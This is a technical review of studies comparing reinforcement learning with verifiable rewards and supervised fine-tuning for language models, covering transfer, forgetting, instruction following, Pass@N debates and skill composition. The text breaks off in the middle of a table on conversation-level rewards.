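In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on 12 benchmarks. Four covered mathematics, and four covered other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams). The last four covered tasks that needed little reasoning, which were answering questions about a passage, following precise instructions, spotting invented facts, and applying common sense about time.

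They summarise the results in a Transferability Index (TI), which compares a model with the version before its reasoning training. For a group of n benchmarks, the average relative gain is

ΔR = (1/n) Σ (score after − score before) / score before

and the index for a group is

TI = 100 × ΔR(group) / ΔR(mathematics)

If training raises maths scores by 50% on average and other reasoning scores by 10%, the index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means other scores fell while maths scores rose.

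Huan and colleagues published indices for 15 models. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained with SFT had a negative index, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. They conclude that the training method affects transfer more than a model's size or family does.

The index can turn tiny changes into large numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B had an index of 104.5 on these tasks after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the tasks gained as much as mathematics did. Most of this comes from CoQA, which tests the model with questions about a passage. The model's CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3%, which the formula counts as a gain of 333%. The sum of the model's four scores fell slightly after training.

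The models also had different starting points. All six reinforcement learning models began as base models, while seven of the nine SFT models began as finished chat models, whose scores had further to fall. OpenThinker2-7B, trained with SFT, fell from 80.0% to 47.7% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. SimpleRL-7B, trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. Although the two finished with similar scores, the survey counts OpenThinker2-7B as a failure of transfer and SimpleRL-7B as a success.

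### The same mathematics taught in two ways

A controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues removes the difference in starting points. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems, either with RLVR on the final answer or with SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. One SFT version imitated solutions with long reasoning traces, and another imitated solutions without them. These are the percentage scores:

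| Benchmark | Before training | SFT with traces | SFT without traces | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
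| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RLVR used only mathematics problems for training, but it raised every score, including programming by 11 points. SFT with traces raised mathematics almost as much, but it lowered programming by 8 points and also lowered the last four scores in the table.

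The raw scores are a better guide here than the index. Huan and colleagues report indices for other reasoning of 79.6 for RLVR and 68.6 for SFT with traces, but applying their formula to the scores above gives about 84 and 86. Most of both recalculated figures comes from the planning test, where the starting score of 10.7% is suspiciously low for multiple-choice questions. On the other three reasoning tests, RLVR raised scores by about 10 points on average and SFT with traces by about 1. SFT without traces has the highest index, 741.5, because the formula divides by the gain in mathematics, which was very small for that version.

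Some of the drop in scores after SFT may come from the format of the model's answers rather than lost ability. HaluEval answers should be "Yes" or "No", so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model seldom answered in the expected form. Huan and colleagues also tested Qwen's finished version of the 14-billion-parameter model, which has a thinking mode that the prompt can switch on or off. It scored 42.9% on IFEval and 5.5% on HaluEval with thinking on, and 90.5% and 70.7% with thinking off. Long reasoning can therefore hide abilities that a model still has on these tests, but it can't be the whole explanation, since SFT without traces produced equally low scores on both.

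The comparison also varied the learning rate, not just the objective. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, was 50 times higher for SFT than for RLVR, so larger steps could have caused part of the damage.

### The same mathematics in two models

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, using maths problems from Huan and colleagues' collection, and got less encouraging results for RLVR. Training ran for 200 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. The table shows some of the percentage scores before and after training.

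| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 14.0 → 25.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling outside software) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
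| IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Cheng and colleagues tested the two models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and on eight of them one model improved while the other got worse. Some of those changes were under a point, but the changes in planning and common sense were large. Both models improved on CoQA and at programming, though Gemma's programming improved only slightly. Both got worse at following instructions and spotting invented facts, and on two safety tests. RLVR on mathematics therefore caused forgetting as well as transfer.

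Qwen was a base model, while Google had already tuned Gemma to follow instructions. Gemma also gained much less in mathematics. A base model may improve at CoQA or planning partly because RLVR teaches it to finish with a usable answer, which a chat model already does. This experiment cannot separate the effect of the model family from that of the earlier tuning.

Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 54.3% on the planning test in Cheng and colleagues' study, but 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' earlier one. Most of the 55-point gain in the earlier study is therefore probably due to how the researchers prompted or graded the untrained model. IFEval and HaluEval scores fell after RLVR in the newer study, although both had risen in the earlier one. This could be because the newer run was 60 steps longer or because the evaluation settings differed.

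When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its score on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, rose from 23.6% after mathematics alone to 30.2%. Planning improved further, from 66.1% to 72.1%, but instruction following fell further, from 59.6% to 56.7%.

Two of Qwen's failures suggest that the losses had different causes. One ToolUse question asked for five facts about axolotls. The original model made the correct request to the fact-finding tool and stopped. The trained model made the same request but failed to stop, inventing further interaction and repeating the call, so the grader marked it wrong. On a HaluEval question, the trained model accepted a claim that *First for Women* was older than *Arthur's Magazine*, although the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s. Its answer was in the right format, so this was an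 error of judgement.

### Strategies that training favours

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating a model's choice of strategy, such as searching through all the cases, from its choice of steps to carry that strategy out. RLVR raises the probability of every strategy that earns a reward on the training problems. It helps on a new task only if some of those strategies also work there.

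In the idealised version, training continues until only the favoured strategies remain, and these keep their original proportions. The probability that the model picks a valid strategy on a new task is then

P(valid after training) = P₀(favoured and valid) / P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is the probability under the original model. Suppose two models can each use four strategies on a new task, and that training on mathematics favours the first two:

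| Strategy | Model A, before → after | Model B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Set up equations | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.1 → 0.25 |
| Try every case | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 0.75 |
| Answer in one line | 0.4 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 |
| Search the passage | 0.1 → 0 | 0.4 → 0 |

If the new task can be solved either by trying every case or by answering in one line, training lowers model A's chance of picking a valid strategy from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises model B's from 0.5 to 0.75. The effects are opposite because the models had different habits before training. If the task could be solved only by searching the passage, both models would fail every time.

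The theory treats SFT differently because SFT reinforces only the strategies in the example solutions. If every example set up equations, both models would learn to do only that and would fail the task that accepts cases or one-line answers. The damage therefore depends on how well the examples suit the model trained on them. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B, and Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on ten. A Qwen teacher probably solves problems more as a Qwen student would, but a single pair of models is weak evidence, and Gemma again had more to lose because of its earlier tuning.

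Some of the losses after SFT are too large for forgetting alone to explain. Both models fell to 0% on a set of science questions; Qwen had scored 42.2% before SFT. The test limited each response to 4,096 tokens, so the models likely failed because they were still reasoning when they were cut off.

The theory shows that reweighting existing strategies can produce both transfer and forgetting, but it is simplified. It assumes a fixed list of strategies, and its predictions about scores on a new task assume that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on that task. Real training also stops long before the unfavoured strategies disappear. Cheng and colleagues used the theory to interpret scores they already had, which is a much easier test than predicting them.

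### Why SFT usually forgets more

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting more fairly by trying many settings for each method, including different learning rates. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They then used six other benchmarks to compare forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on those benchmarks, but SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. A higher learning rate therefore does not fully explain why SFT causes more forgetting. Bansal and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models showed a similar difference.

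Shenfeld and colleagues suggest this happens because reinforcement learning finds solutions closer to the original model. They measure closeness with the KL divergence, the same formula that distillation uses to compare a student with its teacher. To study this with little compute, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and accepted any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit.

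Suppose the network sees a handwritten 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "8" and "7" 0.2 each. Rewarding any even label removes the "7" and leaves "4" at 0.75 and "8" at 0.25, in the same proportion as before. SFT on examples that label every even digit "8" moves all the probability to "8". Both networks now answer perfectly. With the new network as teacher and the old one as student, the divergence is 0.22 after rewarding even labels and 1.61 after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution with the smallest such divergence. Cheng and colleagues' theory relies on the same property, that favoured strategies keep their original proportions.

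The small network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, a skill it could forget while training on digits. The KL divergence on the digit task, calculated with the old and new networks swapped, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot. Measures of how much the network's internal numbers had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

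Two further experiments show that imitation itself does not cause the forgetting. In the digit task, the researchers worked out the correct labels closest to what the original network would have predicted. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, they trained the language model to imitate only its own correct answers, and it retained about as much as with full reinforcement learning. With another method, which used both right and wrong answers from outside the model, it forgot about as much as with SFT.

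Whether other skills improve depends largely on whose answers the model learns from. Switching the objective from imitation to reward usually also changes the source of the answers, and the comparisons by Huan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues change both at once. A developer could keep some of the advantage of RLVR by choosing SFT examples that resemble the model's own successful answers.

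Shenfeld and colleagues found this pattern in a model with three billion parameters. They don't yet know whether it holds for the largest models, or why a larger divergence on one task damages others. They measured overall forgetting, which could hide a loss on a single skill, such as the 7 points that Qwen lost on IFEval in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

### The cost for following instructions

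In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this loss by adding one to three requirements to maths problems, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. A program checked the requirements separately from the mathematics. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every requirement for only 50.7% of the 420 prompts.

They also trained four base models on mathematics using SFT on solutions from another reasoning model, RLVR, or both. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each model met every requirement.

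| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RLVR | RLVR only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

All the instruction-following scores fell, but most of the drops were small. With reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) alone, three of the models followed two to eight fewer prompts out of 420, which could be chance. But Qwen2.5-7B followed 23 fewer with RLVR and 34 fewer with supervised fine-tuning. The scores also had little room to fall, because base models follow instructions poorly.

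Another change to the reward reversed most of Qwen2.5-7B's decline in meeting the requirements in prompts. Fu and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the final answer. With the bonus, the trained model met the requirements in 14.5% of prompts, compared with 10.5% without it. It also kept most of its gain in maths, as its average score rose from 13.6% before training to 24.8% with the bonus and 28.4% without it. The bonus did not help the two Math models.

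Longer reasoning seems to be part of the reason models can get worse at following instructions after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Fu and colleagues further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning, using different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model met the requirements in 19.0% of prompts and scored 28.7% on mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it met the requirements in 14.3% of prompts and scored 39.8% on mathematics. A developer who rewards only correct answers has a reason to allow the longer responses.

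Models that ignore an instruction often still have the ability to follow it. Repeating the requirements at the end of the reasoning, just before the final answer, raised the share of prompts in which Qwen3-32B met them from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its accuracy in mathematics from 70.0% to 63.8%.

The largest reported loss from reinforcement learning alone is in Huan and colleagues' survey, where DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 59.8% on IFEval, down from 83.8% before training. The size of this loss is uncertain because the starting score is oddly high for a base model. It is higher than the 79.1% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model and far above the 57.2% for the 14-billion-parameter base model.

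RLVR can weaken or improve instruction following. Olmo 3's score for following precise instructions nearly doubled during its RLVR stages, and four of the other five models trained with reinforcement learning in Huan and colleagues' survey improved on IFEval by 1 to 6 points. Instruction following seems most at risk when the reward covers only mathematics and the responses grow long.

### What can be predicted before training

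The safest forecast is that RLVR on mathematics will improve mathematics, though by much less in a model that is already well tuned, as with Gemma. SFT on another model's long solutions will probably damage more unrelated skills than RLVR, especially if those solutions differ from what the student would have written. Before training, a developer can check for this by measuring the probability the model assigns to the example solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that less probable examples should cause more forgetting, although they measured the divergence after training and did not test it as a forecast.

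Reinforcement learning on mathematics particularly risks harming performance on tasks that need a short answer or an exact format. It also risks making models say "I don't know" less often, as ordinary RLVR did in all four models that Shi and colleagues trained. A developer who cares about these behaviours has good reason to reward them from the start.

Nobody can yet predict reliably whether RLVR on mathematics will help or harm a particular model at planning, science or common sense. Knowing the training data and objective is not enough, because training on the same mathematics changed Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues' theory suggests that a developer would also need to know which strategies the model uses on the new task before RLVR, which of them work, and which the training problems will favour. Sampling answers from the model before RLVR could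 reveal the first two. The third is harder to determine, because it depends on how similarly the model represents the two kinds of problem internally.

Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps of training and used them to predict the scores up to step 350. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning. A developer who wants to know how a new reward affects other skills therefore has to keep testing those skills throughout training.

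## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or makes it more reliable

In Cheng and colleagues' theory, RLVR only redistributes probability among strategies that a model already has. If real training works the same way, its gains come from models more often solving problems they could already solve occasionally. Researchers have argued over whether it does since 2025, mostly using Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts.

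### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics they used base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K's word problems to the 2024 AIME competition. Each model made at least 128 attempts per problem, and up to 1,024 on AIME.

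With one attempt per problem, the RLVR models scored higher than the base models, by nearly 30 points in some comparisons on AIME. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook the RLVR models. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar in programming and on problems with pictures.

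The base models also solved nearly everything that the RLVR models solved. On AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model's existing reasoning more efficient but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

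A higher temperature helped the RLVR models slightly but did not close the gap, so a lack of variety in their samples does not fully explain it. By contrast, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. The test can therefore detect a wider range of ability when a model learns from outside solutions.

In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved with 1 attempt and with 256.

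| Training steps | Training problems: 1 | 256 | New problems: 1 | 256 | MATH500: 1 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the single-attempt scores had more than doubled, but the range of solvable problems had hardly changed. On MATH500, the range was slightly wider with all six reinforcement learning algorithms that the team tried. It clearly narrowed only later. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so the model was largely fitting the 2,000 problems it kept seeing. That overfitting, rather than RLVR itself, may explain some of the narrowing.

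### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model given hundreds of attempts at a problem may reach the right answer at least once through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied RLHF) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, with an eight-billion-parameter model judging the reasoning. By this measure, the RLVR model DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

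They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a reward for the final answer favours correct reasoning. Let a be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, b the chance after incorrect reasoning, and c the share of attempts that reason correctly. The average reward is ca + (1 − c)b. An attempt with correct reasoning beats this average by

(1 − c)(a − b)

and an attempt with incorrect reasoning falls short of it by c(a − b). If a is 0.9, b is 0.1 and c is 0.2, the average reward is 0.26. Correct reasoning earns 0.64 more than that and incorrect reasoning 0.16 less, so training makes correct reasoning more frequent.

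This proof is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because a model that reasons correctly more often is more reliable. If the model never reasons correctly about a problem, c is zero and training has nothing to reinforce. The experimental result is stronger evidence against their conclusion, but it depends on the judge. Wen, Liu and colleagues confirmed the judge's reliability with manual checks. Even so, a judge that often rejected untidy but valid solutions from the base model could produce the same ranking.

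To check for lucky answers, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems themselves. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems they checked, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out an ambiguous case. This is good evidence for GSM8K, but the evidence for AIME is weak because they checked so few problems.

One of the two AIME solutions printed as examples of the base model's correct reasoning shows how hard such reasoning is to judge. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so whether the solution counts as correct reasoning depends on how strictly the reader treats arithmetic errors.

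Lucky answers matter less in programming, where a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues found the base model's advantage there too, so luck can't explain all of it. But the programming evidence is also divided. Wen, Liu and colleagues report that another team's RLVR model kept a lead over its base model on recent LiveCodeBench problems, however many attempts the two made.

### Longer training on more varied tasks

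Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would widen the range of problems a model can solve. According to Cheng and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that it did. The gains were larger on tasks where the original model solved few problems. *ProRL* suggested that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped training before the models could explore. It also reported that Pass@N fell in some cases.

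Training for longer is not enough on its own, since Yue and colleagues' model narrowed as training continued. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which also studies prolonged training, describes one run whose programming scores dropped sharply when the researchers simply extended it. In other runs, progress stalled while the model suddenly moved much further from its reference model, an earlier copy that a penalty keeps it close to. The researchers dealt with both problems by replacing the reference with a copy of the current model and restarting the optimiser, which sets the size of each training update. After a reset, the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards where it began. This could let training reach solutions that the original model would almost never produce, but it also removes a safeguard against forgetting.

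### Gains where success was rare

Cheng and colleagues found both widening and narrowing in the same two models. They drew 1,024 responses per problem before and after RLVR on mathematics. These are the percentages solved:

| Benchmark | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 1,024 attempts | Gemma, 1 attempt | Gemma, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
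| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet (planning moves for boxes) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In mathematics, Pass@1024 fell in five of the six comparisons, but the drops involve few problems. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the original model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Its gain on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems. Neither change is statistically significant. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate as high as 0.29%.

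They also tested GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, where the original Qwen solved 100% within 1,024 attempts. This isn't evidence of knowledge, because random guessing among four options would find the right letter for about 99% of questions within 16 attempts.

The BoxNet results are harder to dismiss. Qwen improved both with a single attempt and with many, although its training contained only mathematics. Gemma solved 14 new problems and still solved all 16 of its old ones, but it solved the old ones less often, so its single-attempt score fell. On one BoxNet problem, the original Gemma failed all 1,024 times and the trained model succeeded 749 times, so the success rate rose from at most about 0.3% to 73%. Cheng and colleagues compared a pair of answers to this problem, in which the original model's plan delivered one of three boxes and the trained model's plan delivered all three.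 Reminding the original model in the prompt to deliver every box would help show whether it lacked the skill or only stopped too early.

The losses can be as large as the gains. When the training data also included programming, Qwen's Pass@1024 on CodeContests, the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, fell from 63.1% to 60.5%. On one problem, the original model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts, too many to be rare luck, and at least one of those programs sorted the numbers first. The trained model wrote no correct programs because all of its attempts were too slow.

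Pass@1024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, can rise even when training adds no new skill. Suppose the original model already uses a valid strategy once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises that to once in 100. Pass@1024 then goes from about 10% to almost 100%. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that shifting probability between existing strategies can raise or lower Pass@N.

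Counting strategies leaves the same uncertainty. RLVR reduced the number of strategies that Qwen used per question, most of all in programming. On one problem, the original model used three strategies across its 16 responses, while the trained model used the most common one every time. Overall, however, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 responses.

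Those strategies may not be new to the model, because a second batch from the original model would also contain strategies missing from the first. The expected share of responses in that second batch that use a missing strategy is roughly the number of strategies that appeared exactly once in the first batch, divided by 16. If there was one such strategy per question, about 6% of the second batch would count as new, nearly half of the 12.7%.

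### New combinations of old skills

RLVR might also create an ability by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. Researchers can test this with artificial tasks, where they know exactly which skills a problem needs. One such task, described in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), has 24 simple operations on strings of text. The model has to apply several in a row, and the reward depends only on the final string. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, which introduced the task, reported that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine operations it already knew.

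Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, reached a similar conclusion with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree showing which sums use the results of others. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training, and puzzles whose solutions had tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with some lopsided ones.

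Two 2026 experiments found that a model needs some experience of combining skills before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each problem chained several pieces of arithmetic. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string operations. A warm-up on composed examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the direct method's token budget.

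*Select and Improve* acknowledges that its result is in tension with the earlier string experiment. The most likely explanation is that the starting models differed in how often they succeeded by chance. If a model gets each of four steps right half the time, one attempt in 16 succeeds and earns a reward. If it gets each step right 5% of the time, only one attempt in 160,000 succeeds, and training would probably never produce a success to reinforce.

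Skills also seem to combine more easily when each step uses the result of the one before. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems in pairs, so that the second needed the answer to the first, and trained models on them. On chains of three problems, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 74% after this training, compared with 46% after training on separate problems. *OMEGA* (2025) used a harder test that required models to integrate two mathematical skills. Models that had mastered both skills separately usually failed. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero.

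The same limit appears in programming. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on programming tasks that the model had rarely solved before. The trained model could combine its new skills and apply them to harder versions of the tasks, but it still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. RLVR can therefore produce combinations that a model almost never managed before, but there is much less evidence that it can produce a new idea.

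### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

How much a model can already do depends on its pretraining, so researchers have started applying reinforcement learning at different points during pretraining. When Bansal and colleagues applied it to their one-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion of its 50 billion pretraining tokens, the model's GSM8K score rose from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

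Direct reinforcement learning raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32. When SFT came first, it raised Pass@32, and reinforcement learning then raised Pass@1 but slightly lowered Pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that this drop comes from the SFT stage, because a model already trained on worked solutions has less left to discover.

This does not settle the dispute. Yue and colleagues' maths models also went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without SFT, and the range of problems they could solve still narrowed. The simplest explanation for the difference is the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' base models often needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the trained ones, so a test that stops at 32 could miss this. The weak early models also had more room to improve. Some of their gain may come from learning the format, since the untrained models needed eight worked examples in the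 prompt and the trained ones needed none.

The early results were also fragile. Some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them. Reinforcement learning was less effective than SFT on harder problems from the MATH benchmark. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did. A model's Pass@N before reinforcement learning also predicted how well it would do afterwards.

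*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar dependence in chess. The study pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning examples and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining improved faster. Reinforcement learning evidently builds on what pretraining provides, but a model whose score rises from 2% to 18% has still learned something beyond what pretraining gave it, even if it needed the initial 2% to improve.

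### How much reliability is worth

Yue and colleagues note that, given an astronomical number of attempts, a program that picked tokens at random would produce the right reasoning. The claim that the base model could already do something is therefore true of almost anything unless it specifies a number of attempts. The choice of that number, and therefore the line between ability and reliability, depends on what the model is for.

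A skill that a model rarely uses successfully is of little use to most people. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a user would need about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one right answer, and would then have to find it among the wrong ones. Someone who asked once would conclude, correctly for practical purposes, that the model couldn't solve the problem. Training that raised the success rate to 70% would give that person an ability they did not have before, whether or not the skill was new to the model.

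Greater reliability on each step also gives a model new abilities on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it completes the task 35% of the time, without learning any step it couldn't do before.

Rare successes are more useful when a program can pick them out. A mathematician with a formal proof checker may prefer a model that solves more problems in 1,000 attempts to one that solves more on the first try. Developers care about rare successes because further training can reinforce them. Someone testing whether a model can do something dangerous may consider even one success in 1,000 attempts too many. For all these purposes, a model that can solve fewer problems over many attempts counts as less capable, even if its benchmark score has risen.

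Ordinary RLVR suits users badly when they want several answers at once. A doctor may need a list of possible diagnoses, but a model rewarded for one correct answer does best by always giving the most likely one. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response and rewarded it for each correct one. On a set of medical cases, its three answers scored 0.79 for correct diagnoses, compared with 0.62 for three separate answers from a model trained by ordinary RLVR. The accuracy of its first answer fell from 50% to 42%.

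In programming there was no such trade-off. The three programs were almost always different, and the first was correct 49% of the time, compared with 29% after ordinary RLVR. The comparison overstates the new reward's benefit, because the untrained model had already reached 34% when asked for three programs. The result still suggests that much of the narrowing comes from rewarding a single answer, and that developers can avoid some of it by rewarding a set of answers.

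## Rewarding help to a person over a whole conversation

A list of three programs helps a person only if one of them does what the person wanted. People often leave out details that determine the correct answer, so one question can help more than several guesses. Ordinary preference tuning gives a model little reason to ask, because it scores each reply separately and a question usually looks less helpful than finished work. Since 2025, several teams have tried rewards that depend on how the rest of the conversation goes, how much effort it takes from the user, or which decisions the model leaves to the user. These experiments come close to training on an assistive metric.

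### Valuing a reply by what comes after it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by simulating the turns that might follow it. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. Its prompt contains the user's goal, such as a particular program, while the assistant sees only the conversation. The procedure samples possible continuations after each candidate reply and gives the reply the average value

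V = E[ S − min(λT, 1) + J ]

where S measures how well the final result matches the goal, T is the number of tokens in the conversation, λ sets the price of each token, and J is an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. If the model writes the function at once, its assumptions are often wrong, so S averages only 0.3. With a token penalty of 0.5 and a J of 0.4, the reply's value is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose the model instead asks first how to treat punctuation. If S then averages 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 and J is 0.6, the reply's value is 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.0.

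Wu and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. The untrained model wrote a program that lowercased the text and removed common words, neither of which the user had requested. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred this reply to one that asked questions. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the program was wrong and the other reply contained no program. Only simulating later turns showed a clear advantage for asking questions. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between better results and extra computation.

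The team trained Llama-3.1-8B to help a simulated user write an article, write a program or solve a hard maths problem. These are the results for the version trained with DPO on fresh conversations, next to the untrained model with and without a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the target article.

| | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
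|---|---|---|---|
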